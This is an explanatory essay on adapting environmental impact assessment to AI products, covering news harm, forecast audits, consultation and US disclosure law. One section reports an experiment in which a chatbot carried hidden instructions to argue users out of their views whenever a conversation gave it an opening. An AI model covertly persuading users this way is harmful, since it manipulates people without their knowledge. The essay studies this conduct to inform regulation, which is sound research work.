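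In the main experiment, each round's output replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), asked what happens if developers keep the original data and add to it. They worked out the answer exactly for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. Suppose each round of fitting introduces a random error of average size 1 (measured as a variance). With replacement, the errors pile up, and the total after *n* rounds is *n*. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the total, so its error shrinks by that factor, and its variance by the square of it:

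Total error after *n* rounds = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

After ten rounds the total is 10 with replacement and about 1.55 with accumulation. The accumulated total never passes about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Accumulation also prevented collapse in experiments with language models. In the regression models of *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), however, even 1 percent of synthetic data could stop larger training sets from improving the result.

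Accumulation is closer to what developers do, but the regression model also assumes that the truth stays the same. An archive of newspapers from before 2022 will never contain last week's council vote. For public knowledge, the supply of new reporting, which these models leave out, may matter more than the purity of the archive.

None of these papers identifies a threshold in a real society, and the measured declines aren't enough to establish one. Posting on Stack Overflow fell fast after ChatGPT appeared, but it would have done so whether the site had passed a tipping point or its users had found something more convenient. To show a threshold, researchers would need to see losses speed up beyond a certain level, or a source fail to recover after the pressure eased. National averages could hide this evidence. If 300 newspapers each had a breaking point at a different level, the total number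 of reporters might decline fairly smoothly while one town after another lost its only court reporter.

### Who could count the total?

Companies can't easily count combined effects alone. Brescia and colleagues report that Australian governments mostly leave the job to the companies proposing projects. These companies complain that they can't get data from other companies, and they don't want to share their own. They also worry that an authority will refuse their project because it happens to be the one that crosses the threshold. In the invented newsroom, that would be the search company, which did the least damage of the four.

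AI companies have the same reasons for secrecy, and competition law limits what rivals may tell one another about future launches. A public authority with the legal power to require usage figures and launch plans could keep them confidential and publish only the totals. Without that power, it would depend on what companies chose to share.

Even a weak authority could learn a lot by starting with the newspapers. Duinker and Greig wanted assessors to begin with the valued component and ask how everything together affects it. A newspaper's records show how many readers arrive from each search service, chatbot and phone app, even if those companies keep their own data secret. Media regulators in the five countries could collect these records every month from a sample of papers, along with the number of reporters each one employs. The records would show whether the total number of readers was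 falling and how close papers were to laying people off. They wouldn't show why readers stopped coming, and publishers have their own interest in blaming AI.

This work would have to begin before any one company announced a launch. The Newfoundland committee needed about a year, and the search company has four months. In that time it could ask publishers for their records and write scenarios of what its rivals might do. It should also state how much loss it assumes a local paper can bear. With the newsroom's invented numbers, the paper loses 21 percent of its visits if the phone maker cancels its digest, and the search company's launch is harmless. If the digest goes ahead, the paper loses 29 percent, and the search company can't know which will happen.

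An authority that could see all four products could do more than approve or refuse the newest one. It could ask the larger rival to show more links beside its summaries. If that cut the rival's share of the damage from 9 percent to 5, the search company could launch and the total damage would be 25 percent, the most the paper can bear.

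## How accurate are predictions made before approval?

Every step described so far ends in a forecast, such as BC Hydro's for methylmercury in fish or the search company's for clicks to local newspapers. Researchers check such forecasts through post-audits, which compare what assessors predicted with what happened once a project was finished. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports only "a handful" of post-audits, in which assessors rarely missed an effect altogether but often overestimated or underestimated its size.

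### What auditors count as accurate

In the best-known British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) collected 865 predictions from 28 UK projects and used site visits, interviews and documents to find out what had happened. They could check 488 of the predictions, and rated 383 of those, or 79 percent, as accurate or nearly accurate. They found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. The 383 accurate or nearly accurate predictions were 44 percent of the original 865. Another 105 were wrong, and 377 could not be checked.

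Vague wording also makes a forecast easier to get right. *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998) reported early results from eight UK projects, where 78 percent of the predictions were in words rather than numbers. If an assessor writes that a new road "may cause some increase in noise", the prediction comes true whether the noise rises by 1 decibel or 15.

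In 1987, Culhane and colleagues audited 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements in the United States. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, and even fewer impacts were unforeseen. But only 30 percent of the impacts were close to the forecast without some qualification, and almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague.

Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian projects used a harder test, including only numerical predictions that could be checked against monitoring data. It scored each prediction by how close it came to the measured value, so a forecast of 10 tonnes of dust would score 50 percent if the real figure was 20. The average score was 44 percent, plus or minus 5. Predictions were less accurate when the impact turned out worse than forecast, which is when errors do the most damage.

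Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, recorded 75 actual impacts at six projects in Western Australia and then looked for each one in the earlier documents. Assessors had predicted 57 percent of the impacts accurately and 29 percent inaccurately, and had not predicted the other 14 percent.

| Audit | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
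| Wood and colleagues, UK | Checkable predictions that came true or nearly so | 79% |
| Culhane and colleagues, US | Impacts close to the forecast without qualification | 30% |
| Buckley, Australia | Average closeness of numerical forecasts to measurements | 44% |
| Morrison-Saunders, Western Australia | Actual impacts that assessors had predicted accurately | 57% |

Each auditor measured something different, so these differences don't mean that British assessors forecast better than Australian ones. An AI regulator's choice of measure would affect how companies write their predictions. If the regulator scored them as Wood and colleagues scored builders, a company that predicted "limited effects on publishers" would do better than one that predicted a 10 percent loss of clicks and saw a 14 percent loss.

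Morrison-Saunders argues that accuracy alone can mislead. An assessor who correctly forecasts a dozen minor, temporary effects but misses a permanent one would still get a high score. A warning can also look wrong because somebody acted on it. At the six projects, 150 predictions had no corresponding impact, and in about a third of those cases managers had taken steps that prevented one.

### Why so many predictions can't be checked

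Wood and colleagues could not check 377 of the 865 predictions in their study. The main reasons were missing data, vague or ambiguous wording, and predictions that could be tested only at a particular time. Morrison-Saunders had no information on 18 percent of the predictions in his study because monitoring didn't cover them.

Some of this vagueness is in the writer's interest, because nobody can later show that a prediction of a "minor" impact was wrong, as they could with a number. EIANZ suggests that practitioners leave out uncertainty partly to look confident and avoid challenge. Karkkainen's *Toward a smarter NEPA*, a critique of the US Act, argues that forecasts made before approval are bound to be inexact and open to dispute, so agencies that fear lawsuits often produce long, uninformative statements.

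Auditors also can't check the forecasts for projects that never went ahead. In a Spanish study, *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, Ferrer, De Lucas and colleagues compared 53 assessments with bird deaths at the 20 wind farms that were eventually built. The predicted risk had no clear relationship with the deaths. Assessors had counted birds flying over each site and wrongly assumed that twice as many birds would mean twice as many collisions. According to Reuters Events' *Avian mortality*, wind energy developers funded the research, and only those 20 of the 53 applications had won approval. If the forecasts were this poor, officials may have refused some farms that would have killed few birds.

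Forecasts may also fail because they assume the remedy will work. Maest and Kuipers (2007), in *Importance of Improved Geology and Geochemistry to Improving the Environmental Impact Statement*, reviewed water quality predictions for 71 US mines and compared them with actual water quality at 25. Mining had pushed pollution above the legal standards at 76 percent of the 25. Earthworks, a group that campaigns against mining pollution, adds in its summary of the research that every mine had been predicted to comply. The measures meant to keep the water clean failed at 64 percent of the mines. An AI company that forecasts little harm to newspapers because "prominent links" will protect them makes the same kind of assumption, and should have to state how much harm it expects if readers ignore the links.

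Recent audits have looked at promised benefits and at projects still under construction. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited the economic gains that companies had forecast for coal mines in British Columbia and found that they came late and fell short. Regulators approve environmental harm in exchange for such gains but rarely check that they arrive, as Tumbler RidgeLines explains in *Environmental Impact Assessments not living up to promise, says study*. At Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in England, Glasson has compared forecasts with monitoring data during construction, when an audit can still help the people living next to the site. Each area, such as transport or housing, was rated separately, and accuracy varied among them.

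### Follow-up and adaptive management

If forecasts are this unreliable, approval can't be the end of the process. In *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues divide follow-up into monitoring the project and its surroundings, evaluating the data against predictions and standards, managing any problems, and telling the public what happened. They add governance, which means deciding who must do this work and making sure they do it. Under professional guidelines, the proponent is accountable for follow-up and the regulator should check it. The guidelines also recommend clear performance criteria and monitoring frequent enough to be useful.

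Pinto and colleagues cite frequent criticism that assessment systems neglect follow-up in practice, and recent US guidance has relaxed monitoring further. Academics have audited projects for decades, but only as research, so nobody has to fix the problems they find. Under Canada's 1992 assessment law, follow-up programmes were supposed to check both the forecasts and the remedies. Storey, in *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*, still saw a need for a broader and more practical approach.

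Good follow-up can fix problems that a prediction missed. At one site Morrison-Saunders studied, a company built a seven-metre dam across a brook where lampreys, which are eel-like fish, swim upstream to spawn. Assessors predicted that the lampreys would get past the dam by crossing the land beside it, as long as suitable plants grew there. When managers saw the migration fail, they filled cracks in the wall, smoothed its sharp corners and put up mesh to guide the animals. Later monitoring showed that the lampreys were getting past the dam.

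Across the six projects, 31 impacts called for a response and managers responded to 28. Of those 28, 18 had been predicted wrongly or not at all. Morrison-Saunders concludes that assessment was useful even where its forecasts failed, because it had alerted managers to possible problems and given them systems for dealing with new ones. This may not be usual, since all six projects were in one Australian state, but the finding suggests judging an assessment partly by how well people respond when its predictions are wrong.

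Adaptive management makes that response part of the plan. Managers treat a decision as provisional, monitor its results and change course if the results are bad. This works best when everyone agrees before the project starts on what to measure, what level will trigger action, and what the action will be. The US Geological Survey's *A methodology for post-EIS (environmental impact statement) monitoring* (1979) describes an early version for phosphate mining in Idaho. In it, agencies use monitoring to detect when impacts reach critical levels and to check whether remedies are working, and they collect only essential data.

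Agreeing on the trigger beforehand matters because afterwards there is always a reason to wait. The company has spent its money, customers like the product, and one bad month could be a fluke. However, adaptive management can become an excuse for approving a project that nobody understands. EIANZ warns that the approach needs strong management, well-targeted monitoring and effective responses. It also works only if people can detect the harm in time and undo it, so it suits a badly shaped dam wall better than the extinction of a fish species.

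### What a test before release can predict about an assistant

Software developers can test a product on real people before launch, which dam builders cannot do. But a test can measure an effect correctly and still poorly predict the effect on the public. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a standard persuasion test alongside an imitation of everyday use, so the two can be compared.

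The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation gave it a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds, and everyone else chatted about an unrelated topic.

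The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the one open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect could be zero, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from minus 1.6 to 3.7 points. On an index of three questions, which gave a more precise comparison, the covert chatbot moved people by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much.

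The two conditions also differed in length and focus, so this doesn't show that secrecy makes persuasion weak. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, while the covert chatbot mentioned it in passing. The sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. The researchers also asked people for their views straight after the open conversation, when any effect would be strongest.

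An earlier part of the experiment helps separate these factors. During the settling-in period, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with chatbots, some of which had instructions to be positive about it. People who used those chatbots moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and were still 0.101 away from the others three weeks later. The topic was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that getting people to discuss the subject at all accounts for much of the difference.

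The results also show how a forecast can go wrong. To a first approximation:

Average effect on the population = share of people reached × average effect on each person reached

Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect, 0.034, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on each person reached. A forecaster who had only the result of the open conversation, 0.36, and assumed that the chatbot would reach nearly everyone would predict an average effect ten times too high. Even with the correct share, the forecast would be 0.18, still five times too high, because a passing remark persuades people less than a conversation they were paid to have.

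Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to jobs and money, and they tested the chatbot's hidden instructions on real conversations from the settling-in period. They expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. The same kind of test was good at predicting who would encounter it most. The researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instructions switched on and counted how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. The third of people with the highest predicted rates went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, against 0.78 for the lowest third. They were no more persuaded, though, so the replay predicted exposure but not its effect.

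The experiment may overstate or understate how much a chatbot could persuade people. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which many Americans have no firm opinion, both of which should have made persuasion easier. But a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of only giving it instructions, and could be less restrained. Velez and colleagues recommend that future tests measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is.

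A search company is well placed to do this because it has records of what people typed before the launch. It can count searches about vaccines or elections and run a sample of them through the new feature. Such searches may be a tiny share of the total. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.51 percent of US conversations with its assistant Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But if 40 million people each made ten searches a month, 0.51 percent would be about two million answers a month.

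Widespread use also exposes faults that tests miss. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions will miss the fault about nine times out of ten. At 400 million searches a month, the same assistant would give 40,000 dangerous answers a month. No trial of any size can show effects that appear only across a whole population, such as sameness or the loss of a reporter.

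### Why forecasts go stale

After those five weeks, Velez and colleagues added two features to their chatbot for all three groups. They put an economics story at the top of a daily news digest and offered suggestions for starting a conversation about money or the economy. Three weeks later, the share of the covert group that had encountered the argument had risen from a third to 60 percent, although the hidden instructions had not changed. An assessor who approved the chatbot based on exposure in the fifth week would have been relying on an outdated figure by the eighth. The researchers added the features to give the chatbot more openings for its argument, but a company might add similar ones just to keep people using its product.

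Changing the model can also change the effect. In a separate test by Velez and colleagues, one conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.815 with Claude Sonnet 5. The margins of error are wide enough that part of this gap could be due to chance. Still, a company that replaced one model with the other would need to repeat its test, even if users saw the same page.

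People's attitudes to a chatbot can also change as they use it. In the settling-in period, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Later, members of the covert group trusted it about as much as the others did, but were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. A forecast based on fixed attitudes would have missed all this. Similarly, some birds change their flight paths to avoid wind turbines, which is one reason why bird counts made before construction are a poor guide to the turbines' effects.

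A forecast about an AI feature should name the model, the page layout and the period covered. When any of these changes, the company should repeat the short tests and confirm or replace the forecast. Environmental assessors can often leave a dam's forecast alone for years because the dam stays the same shape.

### Two predictions for the invented case

The search company has to predict how its AI answers will affect local news. It could write this:

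> AI answers may slightly reduce visits to some local news websites. The company will monitor the effect and take appropriate action.

This prediction would come true if clicks fell by 1 percent, or even by 20 percent if the company considered that "minor". It gives no date or comparison, and the company alone would decide what was appropriate. An auditor would either mark it as accurate or classify it as impossible to check.

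The company could instead write this:

> In each country, in both the first and second four weeks after launch, people who see AI answers will click on the local news sites in the attached list 5 to 12 percent less often per search than the random 1 percent of users who keep the old page. If the gap is more than 15 percent in both periods, the company will restore the old page for everyone in that country within three days and will not launch in another country until the regulator has reviewed the cause.

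Suppose people with the old search page click on local news 74 times per 1,000 searches. The company predicts 65 to 70 clicks for everyone else and will withdraw the feature if the number stays below 63. It could base the predicted range on a four-week trial with a small random group during the four months before launch, but the answers would still be new to those people. They might click on links to check the answers, then stop once they trusted them. The company therefore needs to keep the 1 percent on the old page after launch and measure the gap again after every update.

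If the gap settles at 13 percent, the forecast was wrong but the feature stays, and the company should explain the error publicly. Requiring two bad periods keeps one unusual month, such as one with a national election, from forcing a withdrawal. However, newspapers could lose more than 15 percent of these clicks for eight weeks before the company had to act. Eight weeks also fits within the two months planned between country launches, with only a few days to spare.

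The company would still control the evidence. It could shrink the gap by making the old page worse, for example by moving news links further down. The regulator would therefore need access to the click records and should compare the old page's figures with those from before the launch. It would also need to approve the list of news sites and any changes to it.

Restoring a search page takes hours, which makes this kind of adaptive management easier than it is for a dam. Restoring a newsroom is much harder, since a laid-off reporter may have left the profession by the time readers come back. That is why the trigger uses clicks, which change within days, rather than jobs. The 15 percent threshold may still be too high. In the earlier newsroom example, the search page supplied 40 percent of the paper's visits, so a 15 percent loss of those clicks would reduce its total visits by 6 percent. Three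 other products had already reduced the paper's visits as far as it could sustain, and a further 4 percent loss was enough for it to lose its reporter.

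## Who has a say when people disagree about the harm?

Along with its forecast, the search company said it would restore the old page if clicks to local news stayed more than 15 percent below the comparison group's. Click records can show whether the company has crossed that limit, but not whether 15 percent is the right limit. A publisher who has already cut the sports pages might want 5 percent, while someone who likes quick answers might see no need for a limit. Environmental assessors face this kind of disagreement on most large projects. They consult the public, and then someone with authority judges whether the harm is serious enough to matter.

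### Public hearings in Quebec

In a typical consultation, the authority gives notice of a proposal, makes the documents public, takes written comments and sometimes holds hearings. In many systems it must also respond to comments, either by changing something or by explaining why it won't. Without that duty, officials could collect objections and never read them.

Quebec has had a separate office for public hearings, the Bureau d'audiences publiques sur l'environnement (BAPE), since 1978. In 2022–23 the office had about 45 staff and spent 5.6 million Canadian dollars. The environment ministry specifies what an impact study must cover, and the proponent writes the study. The BAPE then opens a 30-day information period. It sets up a consultation centre in the region and holds a meeting where the proponent presents the project and residents ask questions.

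During those 30 days, any person, group or municipality can ask the environment minister for a full hearing. If the minister approves a request, the BAPE's president appoints a commission that can question people and demand documents. A full hearing takes questions before opinions, so people can find out what the proponent plans before they argue about it. For example, a resident can ask how many trucks will pass the school, and a commissioner can insist on a public answer.

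The process can be shorter. If the concerns are limited or local, the commission can hear questions and opinions together and finish in three months. If nobody disputes the need for the project, a two-month mediation may be enough. In each case the BAPE reports to the minister, who must publish the report within 15 days. The cabinet decides and doesn't have to follow the report.

### Whose comments count?

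A government can change its mind after a hearing. In March 2021 a BAPE commission found that the risks of a proposed gas-export plant on the Saguenay outweighed its benefits, and in July the Quebec government, which had earlier favoured the plant, refused it. The hearing may not have decided the matter, since a large investor had already pulled out. At Site C, by contrast, the governments approved the dam despite the harm the panel had found.

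Research on US regulations suggests that some commenters have much more influence than others. The political scientists Jason and Susan Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their final rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Although writing a regulation differs from approving a dam, the public takes part in both in much the same way.

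One likely reason is that commenting takes time and expertise. Unlike a trade association, a nurse on night shifts can't pay someone to read an 18,000-page impact statement. The style of the hearing may matter too. Researchers have described the BAPE's hearings as almost judicial, with a set room layout and a formal order of questions. The formality helps commissioners get answers from a reluctant company, but it also suits people who are used to courtrooms.

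Consultation also tends to come late. A BAPE hearing starts after the proponent has defined the project, so residents may be able to influence where a noise barrier goes but not whether the road is built. A search company at the same stage would have chosen its model, designed its page and perhaps told its investors. Developers have the opposite complaint. André Caillé, a former head of the utility Hydro-Québec, said in 2006 that the BAPE was paralysing all development in the province. Earlier consultation might help both sides, because a plan is cheaper to change before the details are settled.

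The BAPE could also save time by learning from its own hearings. The researchers Mario Gauthier and Louis Simard found that it had few formal ways of doing so, and proponents have noticed that the same topics keep coming up. An AI regulator could keep a public list of the questions people asked about earlier launches and make each new company answer them before consultation begins.

Comment systems are easy to flood. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced 8.5 million of them, using real people's names without their consent, and one college student who opposed the repeal had sent 7.7 million.

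Language models make this harder to detect. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a model that is primitive by today's standards to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and people who tried to pick out the machine-written ones did no better than chance. Weiss later withdrew his comments.

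A flood of comments does the most damage when officials count them as votes. If officials read comments for information, one letter from a retired editor who knows how much a local paper can lose and still survive is more useful than a million copies of a form letter. If they want to know how many people object, they should survey a random sample. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and nobody can flood it because the surveyor chooses whom to ask.

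### When is a loss significant?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI answers save each of the search company's 40 million users three minutes a month, or 2 million hours in total. Suppose also that 30 newspapers in the five countries each lay off their only court reporter. A statistician could estimate the hours saved and the reporters lost more precisely, but couldn't say how many saved hours would make up for losing one reporter.

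An assessor who reports only averages favours the users, perhaps without meaning to. Thirty jobs are a tiny share of employment in five countries, but losing them would leave nobody watching the judges in 30 towns. It is better to report the loss at both scales, as the Site C panel did for the valley's farmland.

Scales can hide these choices. If an impact statement rates a loss of more than 20 percent as "major" and a smaller one as "moderate", the label looks like a measurement even though somebody chose the cut-off. The assessor should publish the cut-offs, and the reasons for them, before anyone knows the results. Otherwise the proponent, which writes the study in many countries, can choose cut-offs that produce the rating it wants.

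Canada keeps part of the political judgement visible by having the environment minister decide whether the harm is significant and the cabinet decide whether it is justified. Voters who disagreed with the approval of the Site C dam knew whom to blame. If a consultant's finding of "not significant" ended the matter, politicians would not have to make that decision, and critics of the project would be left disputing a technical analysis with no elected official to hold responsible.

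### A state that grades beliefs

Those disputes are about how much a loss matters, but with public knowledge, people also disagree about what is true. To rate an assistant's effect on "accurate beliefs" about immigration or a war, a ministry would need an official view of which beliefs are accurate. Companies would soon learn that view and train their assistants to match it.

Even an honest ministry can be wrong. In February 2020 US health officials told healthy people not to wear masks, and in April they reversed that advice. An assistant that recommended masks in March would have failed a test based on official guidance, but passed it a month later. A dishonest ministry could use the ratings to punish dissent, and the legislators who create the ratings can't know who will run the ministry in ten years.

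In the United States, this objection has legal force because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that judges have usually upheld laws that make a company state undisputed facts about what it sells. Laws that make a company speak on contested subjects may face strict scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, a state must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and has drawn it narrowly, and few laws survive. Other rules about commercial speech, such as advertising, face an intermediate test.

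### The two California cases

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, blocked parts of two state laws. One of them, California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed in 2022, closely resembled environmental impact assessment. It required companies to assess any new online service or feature that children were likely to use before launch. They had to consider eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and write a plan to reduce the risks before any child used the product. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, sued.

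In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) held that this requirement probably violates the First Amendment. He argued that a company can't estimate the risk that children will see harmful material without first deciding which material is harmful. California's own example was a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and then sees more content about them. The company would have to form an opinion on which pages about eating disorders are harmful, write it down, and then keep children away from those pages. Smith concluded that the state was compelling speech and turning companies into its censors.

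California replied that the reports would be confidential, but Smith held that the First Amendment can apply to required reports even when only the government reads them. He also thought the state had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters, teaching families to use them and enforcing existing criminal laws.

The other law, AB 587, covered large social media companies. Twice a year they had to report whether and how they defined six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and how many posts they had flagged in each. A company that left out required information could face a penalty of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The law didn't require any company to remove a post or even to have a policy, so a lower court had treated the reports as purely factual.

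Less than three weeks after the NetChoice ruling, the same three judges disagreed with California in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Smith (2024) reasoned that a company takes a side in a political argument when it reveals whether it treats posts about election fraud as misinformation. When California said it only wanted transparency, Smith asked, "transparency into what?" According to Tech Policy Press, the state settled with X in February 2025. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a court made the block on the category reports permanent the following month.

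Both opinions left room for other kinds of reporting. In the NetChoice case, Smith contrasted the children's code with a California privacy rule that requires companies handling the data of 10 million or more consumers to publish figures such as how many people asked them to delete their data. He wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain types of risk "might not create a problem", but the risk in this case was that children would see speech the state disliked. In the X case, Smith suggested that a law could require a company to disclose a sample of the posts it had removed without requiring it to explain the removals, though he didn't say such a law would survive.

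The Ninth Circuit would probably strike down a law that made AI companies predict which false beliefs their assistants would spread, because a company would first have to say which beliefs are false. The court would be much more likely to uphold a law that made them count clicks.

### What other courts have done since

In March 2026, the panel in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Smith, 2026) allowed California to begin enforcing more of the children's code, but the impact assessments remained blocked. The panel also found that terms such as "well-being" and "best interests of children" were probably too vague to enforce, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). Family courts also use a "best interests" standard, but they apply it to one child at a time, whereas a company would have to predict the interests of all its young users at once. "Harm to public knowledge" is at least as vague,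 so a law would need to name something a company can measure, such as clicks per 1,000 searches.

New York has a law much like AB 587, and X sued over it too. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026) reports that Judge John Cronan dismissed the suit in August 2026, finding that "the First Amendment poses no obstacle" and that the law only makes companies speak truthfully about what they offer. New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so the California rulings didn't bind him, and for now courts disagree about whether a state can constitutionally require this kind of report.

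California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general summary of the data they used to train their models. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, asked a court to block the law. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused, reasoning that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. But according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he used the intermediate test for such speech instead of the most lenient one and warned that xAI might still win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

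Some free-speech advocates support the state in that case. The Knight Institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that developers keep the public from learning how their systems work and affect the information ecosystem, and that judges should be lenient towards laws that make accurate facts about products public. xAI has also challenged a Colorado law that requires impact assessments of some AI systems, and the US Justice Department intervened in that case in April 2026, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

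In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily stopped the state from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

| What companies must report | State | Position in late 2026 |
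|---|---|---|
| Risks that a product will expose children to harmful content | California | Blocked since 2023 |
| How they define hate speech, disinformation and similar categories | California | Permanently blocked since 2025 |
| How they define and moderate much the same categories | New York | Judge dismissed X's challenge |
| Summary of the data used to train AI models | California | In force during xAI's appeal |
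| Greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy | California | Allowed |
| Indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk | California | Temporarily blocked |

In California, companies have had more success challenging duties to interpret or predict than duties to report their own activities. If that continues, a US state could probably require a company to report how many clicks its search page sends to newspapers, but it might struggle to require a forecast of how many newspapers will close, which is the central part of an impact assessment.

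Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to tie each disclosure to the product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. They also suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful, as an honest impact assessment often would.

None of these rulings applies to the invented search company, which operates in the EU. The law there already requires very large online services to study some risks to society, but Europeans have the same reasons to worry about a state that grades beliefs. If one of the five governments were hostile to the press, it might welcome the power to decide which sources deserve protection.

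### Counting sources instead of beliefs

One reply to the objection is to leave beliefs out of the assessment and measure the condition of the sources people rely on. An assessor can count clicks to local news, newspaper reporters and active editors of volunteer encyclopedias without taking a position on immigration.

This works well for much of the harm to newspapers and reference works. It also fits Smith's distinction between counting deletion requests and giving an opinion on harmful content. But somebody has to decide which sites are news sources. Suppose a site publishes one report on the town council and 20 articles by a political party each week. If the regulator leaves it off the list, its readers will suspect bias, and if the regulator includes it, the party may set up 50 more. Simple published criteria would help, such as a named editor, a minimum amount of original reporting and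 a policy of correcting errors. A site that the regulator rejects should be able to appeal to a court.

Healthy sources also don't guarantee an informed public. If AI answers gave millions of people the wrong election date but sent more readers to newspapers, measures of the newspapers' health would improve. Counting sources wouldn't reveal slanted answers either.

### Testing only settled facts

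Wrong answers need a separate test, which the assessor could restrict to facts that hardly anyone disputes, such as the date of an election, the result of a council vote or the maximum dose printed on a medicine's packaging. That would leave the regulator little room to impose its opinions, and wrong answers about these facts can do real damage.

The hard part is deciding which facts are settled. One way is to have people with opposing politics choose the questions together and keep only those they all agree on. If each panellist objected to one question in ten, independently of the others, a panel of five would keep 59 percent of the questions (0.9 to the fifth power) and a panel of 12 only 28 percent. Real panellists would often object to the same questions, so they would keep more, but they would still tend to drop the subjects on which people most need reliable information.

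Companies could also dispute that a fact is settled. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and the chemical acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the risk, although the Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about mobile phone radiation in 2019. A company that wanted a question removed from the test would have a reason to fund a few dissenting scientists.

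A test of factual accuracy can also miss slant. An assistant could get every figure about basic income right but mention only the arguments against it. An assessor could detect this by asking the assistant for the best case on each side and comparing the length and quality of the answers, without deciding which side is right. This test suits questions of value, but it would be a bad test on whether vaccines cause autism, where equal treatment would be a fault. Someone still has to decide which questions are about values and which are about facts.

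### Giving the judgement to someone else

The government could also hand the remaining judgements to independent assessors, who could mark the accuracy test and check the company's data. Their independence would depend on who appoints and pays them. The BAPE is semi-autonomous, but its commissions investigate what the minister refers to them. Assessors of AI assistants could have fixed terms and a budget from a levy on all large AI companies, so that no single company or minister could easily punish them for an unwelcome finding.

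Such an assessor might reduce the US legal problem, because the company would hand over data and somebody else would write the opinion. Neither California case tested that arrangement. If the regulator could then order the company to change its answers, the censorship objection would remain.

A citizens' panel is better suited to judging how much a loss matters. In 2016 and 2017 Ireland asked 99 members of the public, chosen to reflect the population, to consider the constitution's restrictions on abortion. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, then recommended far-reaching change. In 2018 voters repealed the restrictions by about two to one. The panel showed that ordinary people could work through a bitter dispute over values and reach a result most voters accepted.

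A panel like that could decide whether quicker answers are worth 30 court reporters losing their jobs. It would be poor at predicting how many reporters will lose their jobs, because its members would depend on the experts the organisers chose. It could also have no real influence if the government were free to ignore it without giving reasons.

These replies support different conclusions. Significance is partly a political judgement, so there is a case for leaving it to officials whom voters can remove, but also for keeping them away from the accuracy test because of the danger of official truth. A workable division would let elected officials, advised by a citizens' panel, decide how much loss of reporting a country will accept, while independent assessors do the measuring. No part of the government would rate what people believe about contested subjects.

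### Whom the search company would consult

Quebec's 30-day information period and its shorter form of hearing together take about four months. That is all the time the search company has, so notice would have to go out in the first week. The media regulators in the five countries could run the consultation jointly, and the company would publish its plan, its forecast and pictures of the new page in every language the page uses.

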